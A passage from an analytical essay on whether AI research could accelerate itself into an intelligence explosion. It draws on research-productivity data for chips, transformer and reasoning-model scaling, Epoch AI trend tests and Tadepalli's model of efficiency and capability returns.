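The crop figures in the last column are extrapolations, since yields only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the contrast is still very large. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues attribute the faster fall to companies continuing to add chip researchers because computing is useful in so many industries. The return to research, r, is about 5 for chips and about 0.3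 for the whole economy.

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks breakthroughs keep progress going. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The earliest were mechanical, like the machines that processed the 1890 US census. Then came relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. Moore's law describes only this fifth technology. Each technology improved exponentially until it reached its limits, and then another took over. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum inside, and then transistors, which don't need a vacuum, replaced them.

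Kurzweil also found that progress was speeding up. The computing power $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Some of this is hindsight. Anyone who traces how a successful technology developed will find a chain of successes, because the approaches that failed didn't lead to it. Airliners also switched technologies, from propellers to jets, but they have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s.

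Kurzweil's predictions are a fairer test. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) named three-dimensional chips as the next technology. In Thorstad's figures, transistor counts were still on trend in 2022, though the 114 billion transistors were on two chips joined together, so the count for a single chip was one doubling lower. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but processors still do most of their calculating in a single layer. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving, but the old technology lasted longer than he expected and the new one has only partly arrived.

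Kurzweil's forecast for speed was less accurate. He assumed that smaller circuits would also run twice as fast, because electrons have less distance to travel, so computing power would quadruple every two years. According to Yudkowsky, the trend in serial speed, which is how fast a processor completes one step after another, faltered in 2004, even though transistor density kept rising as expected. The main obstacle was heat, because a chip overheats if it draws too much power. Processors then ran at three to four billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop processors now run at about six billion.

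Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This was the kind of technological change Kurzweil describes, but extra processors help only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 processors make it 6.4 times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than ten times as fast. The calculations in neural networks are unusually easy to divide, so AI kept benefiting from new chips when much other software did not. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, losing the gain in speed lengthens the doubling time from one year to two, its length in the 1950s.

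Kurzweil plots progress against time rather than research effort, so his chart can't show whether a new technology made researchers more productive. He says that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more useful, which adds to the acceleration. The acceleration he found could therefore come largely from the kind of hiring that Bloom and colleagues measured.

The chip figures in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" begin in 1971, well into the era of integrated circuits, so they can't show how the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors affected research productivity. The paper's figures for the whole economy are more useful here because they include the gains from new technologies. If each new technology had restored the returns that the old one lost, research productivity across the economy would have held steady. Instead, it fell 41-fold, with only a slight recovery during the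 "new economy" of the 1990s. The breakthroughs kept growth going while the number of researchers multiplied, but they didn't reverse the decline in what each researcher achieved.

### The complexity brake and the fished-out pond

Kurzweil had also predicted a "singularity", in which machines improve too fast for people to follow, by about 2045. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, replied that faster chips would not be enough without the right software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected understanding the brain to take far longer than Kurzweil thought, because of the complexity brake, the growing need for specialised knowledge as research goes deeper.

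Bloom and colleagues cite evidence of something similar among inventors, who are now older when they first patent and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn first. But AI companies avoided what was slowing brain science by taking the third route, training neural networks on huge amounts of data without waiting for anyone to explain how the brain works.

Thorstad makes a broader case against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but those that remain are warier and live in deeper water. For example, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer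 than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, and argues that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits are close, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. If it did, the rise from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion would have made computers about 33 million times as intelligent.

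Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also face fishing-out, the dwindling supply of easy ideas, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He concedes that AI would be good at holding large stocks of knowledge. This matters because the complexity brake comes largely from how much a human specialist has to learn, so AI could ease that part of the decline.

### Designers who run on their own chips

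Human engineers designed every generation of chips in this record, and their brains did not get faster as the chips did. Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that designing chips might get harder at the same rate as the designers got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason the two rates should match.

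In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the chip designers are programs running on the chips they design. As in the earlier argument from computing speed, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 18 months, the programs reach infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe those exact numbers, but he thinks progress would be much faster than when people did the research. In his extreme case, minds that think a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and 2,400 years' worth, roughly the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing, in less than 21 hours, so it would be strange if they still took 18 months to design the next chip.

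Walsh objects to arguments from speed by pointing out that a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess. This is a good reply to the claim that speed alone makes a mind clever, but the minds considered here can design chips from the start.

Bloom and colleagues have shown that each doubling of chip density takes more research than the last, whereas Yudkowsky's schedule assumes that every doubling takes the same amount. To correct the schedule, we can increase the research needed by about 15% with each doubling. The resulting chips can run twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and infinitely many fit into less than five years.

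This result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. Bloom and colleagues consider a case in which researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many produce only about 70% more. Each doubling would still take about a third less time than the last. Even their most extreme measure, a 352-fold rise in research effort at Intel and its rival AMD, means only about 31% more research per doubling. To cancel the acceleration, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the last. Yudkowsky quotes Carl Shulman's remark that Intel "does not employ 343 million people", roughly the workforce it would need if its research had grown as fast as its chips.

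The chip record is also a problem for models in which research gets harder very steeply. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam assumes that the work of designing an intelligence grows as the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then make a successor only about 40% better than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and all the gains together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence. Under the same rule, 18 times as many researchers could have made chips only about four times as dense, but chips actually became three million times as dense. Intelligence might be harder to improve than chips, but Naam would need evidence that it is.

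### How much of Thorstad's argument survives

Thorstad is right that AI would not stop good ideas from becoming harder to find, but his example of computer chips weakens his argument. Chips had the smallest β of all the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because the number of researchers grew so fast. Thorstad compounds the rising difficulty over many rounds of self-improvement but not the growing supply of researchers, although an intelligence explosion depends on which grows faster.

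His argument would be stronger for corn or the economy as a whole. If improving AI were like improving the economy, each doubling would take 11 times as much research as the last, and doubling the number of researchers would hardly help. Nobody can tell from the history of chips whether AI is more like chips or corn, so researchers have to estimate the return for AI itself.

His strongest argument is about bottlenecks. The research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted pays for equipment and materials as well as people, and a faster designer can't make silicon crystals grow faster. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years to design and build, and a tenth of that time is physical work that can't be hurried. Even with infinitely fast designers, each generation would take 2.4 months, or a year if physical work made up half of the original time. In either case, progress would speed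 up and then settle at a steady rate, unless the designers also found ways to shorten the physical work. Factories would then have to make enough new chips to replace the old ones, and each plant costs billions of dollars.

The stall in clock speeds also weakens the thought experiment. Since 2004, denser chips have let computers do more things at once but have hardly sped up work that has to happen in sequence. It would therefore be easier to run more copies of a chip-designing program than to make each copy think faster. Yudkowsky considers extra copies the less valuable gain, because some work can't be sped up by dividing it among more workers. Neural networks can use some, but not all, of the extra transistors to think faster.

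Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but they don't determine whether one could start. They still support Thorstad's argument, because the hypothesis he attacks requires growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and transistors ten atoms wide can't shrink much further. Software can improve without smaller transistors or new factories, which is one reason recent models of an intelligence explosion, such as Forethought's, focus on it.

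## Transformers and reasoning models: what two breakthroughs changed

AI researchers can measure how much computation better software saves, as Stockfish's programmers do, because training a language model has a built-in test. The model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens.

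This stage of training is called pretraining. The transformer, a network design from 2017, could reach a given loss with far less compute. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, added a large second stage of training that made models much better at solving problems but didn't change their pretraining loss.

### What each step down the curve costs

As companies put more computing into pretraining, loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

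L = E + A × C^(−α).

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the irreducible error, which remains because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will pick. More computing can reduce only the rest, L − E.

In experiments with small transformers, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put E at 1.9 and found an α of 0.093. To cut the reducible loss by 10%, a company then has to multiply its computing by

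(1/0.9)^(1/0.093) ≈ 3.1.

The next 10% takes another factor of 3.1, and halving the reducible loss takes a factor of about 1,700. Steps of equal size look even worse:

| Reducible loss | Computing, relative to the previous row | Computing, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | – | 1 |
| 2.5 | 7 times | 7 times |
| 2.0 | 11 times | 78 times |
| 1.5 | 22 times | 1,700 times |
| 1.0 | 78 times | 135,000 times |

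These returns diminish faster than those in chess, where each fixed gain in rating costs roughly the same multiple of computing. In the table, the multiple itself keeps growing. (How much a step is worth is another matter. A small fall in loss could carry a model past the threshold for many useful tasks at once.)

A breakthrough can change this curve by lowering A or raising α. Lowering A reduces the computing that every training run needs, say to a tenth. That gain is one-off, because each further 10% cut in reducible loss still takes 3.1 times as much computing as the last. Raising α reduces that multiple. At an α of 0.12, a 10% cut would take 2.4 times as much computing, and halving the reducible loss would take about 320 times as much instead of 1,700. The saving from a higher α grows with the size of the training run, so it may be hard to notice in a small experiment.

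A higher α means a higher return to computing, but not necessarily a higher return to research, r, which also depends on how much work it takes to find the next improvement.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, the most popular kind being the LSTM (long short-term memory). Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can instead directly use any earlier token within its context window when it processes each token. During training, it also processes all the tokens of a text at once, which suits modern chips.

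Gundlach and colleagues studied where the efficiency of modern language models came from. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers first swapped out components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

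That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With an α of 0.093, going from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the transformer's computing by about 27, so it must multiply the LSTM's by about 100. In that range, each 10% cut in reducible loss multiplies the computing needed by nearly five for the LSTM and by 3.1 for the transformer. The transformer therefore made loss fall faster as computing increased.

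Later improvements to the transformer brought only one-off gains. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of their transformer with older versions, the scaling curve shifted but its slope hardly changed.

They did find one other improvement that helped more at larger scale. Under a rule from 2020, companies were supposed to use most of their extra computing to train bigger models. In 2022, researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. A company following the old rule would have wasted more and more computing as its training runs grew.

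To estimate the total, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, it is easiest to compare them by counting doublings of efficiency:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
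| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

A factor of 6.5 remains between this total and the earlier estimate, which better data or many small improvements might explain.

The 352 figure comes from a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the estimate at 10²² operations. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the doublings when Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the slopes 25% larger or smaller. I worry more that LSTMs might have done better with the same effort, because the field spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs.

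If the result holds, it complicates the case for a software intelligence explosion, because that case assumes a fixed stock of chips, and much of the measured progress in algorithms came from running the transformer with ever more computing power. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold. They also show that the apparent rate of progress depends on which older design is used as the baseline. As training runs grow, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, rises by 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of two over ordinary transformers. An estimate of r that uses the 63% figure would attribute to research some gains that came from buying more chips.

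### Recipes and datasets

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* didn't test the effect of training data, but it estimated, with low confidence, that better datasets gave a gain of threefold or less. Patel and Han (2026) tested that effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models using combinations of the two, such as an old recipe and new data, with up to 10¹⁹ operations.

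The researchers couldn't compare losses because the models were trained on different texts, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and worked out how much computing each improvement saved. For training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or nearly doubled every year.

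The model figure agrees reasonably well with the earlier experiments. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2's, and GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 3.7 covers only later refinements. The data figure is much higher than threefold. One reason may be the choice of test. The newest dataset used a filter trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, and this could help more with benchmark questions than with predicting text in general.

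The threefold advantage of data over model design may not hold at the largest companies, because it was measured with a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget above. Small models have limited capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas large models can learn from good text even when it is mixed with plenty of bad text. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it many times. Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and tests with small models can't detect that benefit.

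Data has an obvious source of diminishing returns, since the internet is finite and the same text can only be filtered so much. Text written by AI might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. They do mention a counterargument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that much of the progress on data came from trying a new filter, training a model and checking the result, which automated researchers could do in bulk.

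### Models that work through problems

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. The scores appear to come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, lists GPT-4o at about 129 and o3 at about 147.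 Models without reasoning training had improved by about 6 points a year, so even this smaller gap of about 18 points equals three years of progress at that pace. OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which makes the equal losses less surprising. The comparison rules out better pretraining as the source of the gain, but it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of everything else that changed in those 11 months.

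DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the Chinese company made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 model further and released the two less than a month apart. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of about one year's progress at the old pace.

Reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing would have, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. By the scaling law above, an increase of that size cuts reducible loss by 19%. Unlike a better architecture, though, reasoning increases the computing needed for every answer, because the model has to generate its reasoning each time it is asked a question.

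### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If reasoning was only a one-off gain, scores should have jumped once and then risen at the old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure already means that the time horizon is growing exponentially.

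The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which grew the slowest, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date and is the shape an intelligence explosion would have in its purest form.

For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't rule them out, but it doesn't particularly support the hyperbola either.

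Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026 and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two trend lines were 4.7 points apart when the first reasoning models came out. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, if the trend for non-reasoning models is extended to that date. Roughly a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump and three quarters from the steeper slope, which suggests that reasoning was much more than a one-off gain.

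In WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no acceleration, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, which includes much of AI research.

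The measures are also open to doubt. A straight line on the ECI means steady progress only if a point is worth as much at 150 as at 130, and nothing guarantees that. The time horizon has a known distortion. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

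The timing is also slightly off, since *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The early date may be an artefact, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump tends to bend too early when the data contain a jump. But around that time companies were also giving models more computing per answer and doing more reinforcement learning generally, and nobody can cleanly separate these changes.

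The blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's models accounted for all of the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, a second breakthrough wouldn't be needed to explain Anthropic's faster progress.

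### Are the returns to reasoning falling?

A steeper line against time is not the same as a higher return, because companies may simply have been putting in more effort each year. It would help to know what reinforcement learning achieved while pretraining stood still, and OpenAI's models come close to such an experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's scores for the main models give the following picture:

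| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the previous row | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 5.4 | 15 |

The pace fell by more than half between o1 and GPT-5.2, presumably while OpenAI was spending more on reinforcement learning. That is what diminishing returns would look like. The pace then recovered in 2026, when pretraining began to improve again.

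I wouldn't rely too heavily on this, because most of the fall comes from the first row of gains, which includes the initial jump. The later gains are only three or four points each, and the scores are uncertain by about two. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2 released the same day, scored 155.1, which would remove the slowdown from that row. Even the slower pace of 2025 was well above the old 6 points a year.

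The overall ECI frontier, the best score from any company, shows no slowdown. It rose about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and at the same rate from then until June 2026. But reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gains in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If pretraining contributed more in 2026 and the frontier rose no faster, something else probably contributed less.

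METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly moves, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They also suggest that the balance between this kind of progress and progress in pretraining has shifted over time at OpenAI. This is a hypothesis in a preliminary note, but it fits the table, where reasoning drove progress in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining accounted for part of it in 2026.

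Reinforcement learning could also have looked better than it was because it started small. Suppose it begins with a hundredth of the computing that pretraining gets, and a company increases it 40-fold a year while pretraining grows fourfold. After two years the two are equal. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing, unless it takes computing from pretraining. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computing adds 9 ECI points, the gains drop from about 14 points a year to about 5. They drop because a one-time catch-up has ended, while the return to each tenfold increase stays the same. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they spend on reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much of this catch-up remains.

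In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives another reason to expect limits. He writes that the other methods for building AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model should eventually stop improving it, and starting from a better pretrained model should allow further gains. R1's improvement over V3 shows how much reinforcement learning could improve one pretrained model, but not when the gains would stop.

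Longer thinking costs more, because a model that writes ten times as much working costs roughly ten times as much to run. Ord has argued that the costs of AI are rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One commenter there proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon. If a model's horizon goes from one hour to two while its cost per task goes from $10 to $20, an hour's worth of human work still costs $10. If the cost per task goes to $40, the same hour's worth costs $20, and progress of that sort ends when people become cheaper than the model. But the price of a given level of ability is falling, so a task that is too expensive for AI one year may be affordable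 the next.

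## A calculation of whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration

If AI researchers kept reducing the computing power needed to run AI, progress could keep speeding up without new chips or people, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI worked out the conditions for one and checked them against data on recent AI progress.

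### The growth equation

Tadepalli starts from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research going on, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, as when two teams try the same idea. If λ is 0.7, doubling the amount of research speeds up progress by only 62%, because 2^0.7 is about 1.62.

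The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as it did for Stockfish and computer chips. The growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ A^(−β), so if β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same amount of research makes it grow half as fast. AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

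In the usual version of this model, AI adds to R by adding researchers, and enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore splits research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. A fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of computing, Z, share the work. As technology advances, efficiency (ν) rises and the share of tasks that only humans can do (1 − α) shrinks:

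ν = cA^η

1 − α = A^(−μ).

Efficiency is still work per unit of computing, so the AI workforce is νZ. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If η is 1, efficiency doubles whenever technology doubles. If μ is 0.5, the share of tasks that only humans can perform halves whenever technology quadruples.

Another number, σ, describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At σ = 0, the extra work doesn't help, as when a company has plenty of people to write code but nobody to decide what to test. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so every kind of task remains necessary.

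### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β.

For AI research to sustain its own acceleration, efficiency has to rise faster than ideas get harder to find, and the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink fast enough that human work doesn't limit the overall pace.

Take a company with 100 human researchers and enough computing for an AI workforce equivalent to another 100. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, his formula gives the following amounts of research, measured in human researchers:

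| AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent to 100 researchers | 200 | 200 |
| Equivalent to 100,000 researchers | 580 | 96,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce grows a thousandfold but research less than triples, because people still have to do half the tasks. However much AI labour the company adds, research can never exceed 591. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which some parts of a process become almost free and the parts that haven't improved take up nearly all of the cost.

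If only capability improves, the company gains nothing at all. AI can now do almost every task, but the same computing has to cover more of them, and the total workforce is still equivalent to 200 people. (Capability would help a company whose AI workforce was already much larger than its human one, but only up to the size of the combined workforce.)

The conditions follow from these limits. Research can't exceed the combined workforce, L + cZA^η. Once AI does most of the work, this grows as A^η, so the growth rate of technology can rise no faster than A^(λη−β). Research also can't exceed what the human researchers allow, which is

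L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) = L A^(μ/(1−σ)).

That limits the growth rate to something proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β). If either exponent is negative, progress eventually slows, however large the other is. If both are positive, growth keeps getting faster, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

AI never takes over research completely in this model, because the share that only humans can do keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Earlier models, such as Forethought's, assumed full automation and described what would happen next. Tadepalli's conditions depend on how fast AI is taking over tasks, which people can try to measure today.

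### Estimating the two returns

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure λ, β, η and μ separately. But if research and technology have both been growing at steady rates, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of research to equal β times the growth rate of technology. The unknowns then cancel, leaving two ratios of growth rates:

efficiency return = λη/β = g_ν / g_R

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β) = k × s × g_h / ((1−σ) × g_R).

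Both have to be above 1. Tadepalli used these inputs, with growth rates compounded continuously, so that 0.92 a year means growing about 2.5-fold:

| Input | Value | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g_ν, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Average of four measures |
| g_R, growth of research | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at OpenAI and other AI companies since late 2022 |
| g_h, growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's tests, where the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 |
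| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency compared with growth of training computing |
| k, how work is spread over long tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times on METR's tasks |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Epoch AI's economic model of automation |

Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the falling cost of using openly available models to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this measure of efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year. The other half is split equally among three measures. Efficiency doubled every 8.4 months in training language models and every 9 months in training image-recognition systems. The third measure is the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent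 of scale, which is only about 9% a year.

Capability was harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He looked at how much of the work in METR's test suite comes from tasks of each length. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

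The efficiency return, which is the report's r, is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. By the simple formula in the opening section, an r of 1.07 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last. If r were 0.45, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last, and if it were 2.52, about a third less time.

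To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In 37% only the capability return did, in 7% only the efficiency return did, and in 7% neither did. These shares depend on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give different results. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

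The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

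Unfortunately, efficiency growth is also where the sources disagree most. If we used only the science questions, the efficiency return would be 1.36. If we used only the gains that don't depend on scale, it would be 0.10. Tadepalli gives the scale-independent figure a sixth of the weight, but it has some claim to more, since a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. (It also leaves out improvements in training data, so it is probably too low.)

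Dividing one growth rate by another can mislead when growth isn't steady, as the Stockfish estimate showed. The ratio understates the true return if AI progress was speeding up during the years measured, and overstates it if progress was slowing down. Tadepalli also had to combine figures from different periods. Staff growth is measured since late 2022, while the science-question figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

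The capability return has more room for error, but it rests on weaker data. The estimate of k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. AI research includes projects that take months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than that research and are scored automatically. With the lowest k in the range, the capability return falls to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, it would be about 0.5, and people would hold up progress.

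### Why estimates of r differ

Other researchers had already estimated r for AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collected evidence from several fields. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated it separately for language models and computer vision. Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a value of r for the later Forethought model mentioned in the opening section.

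| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
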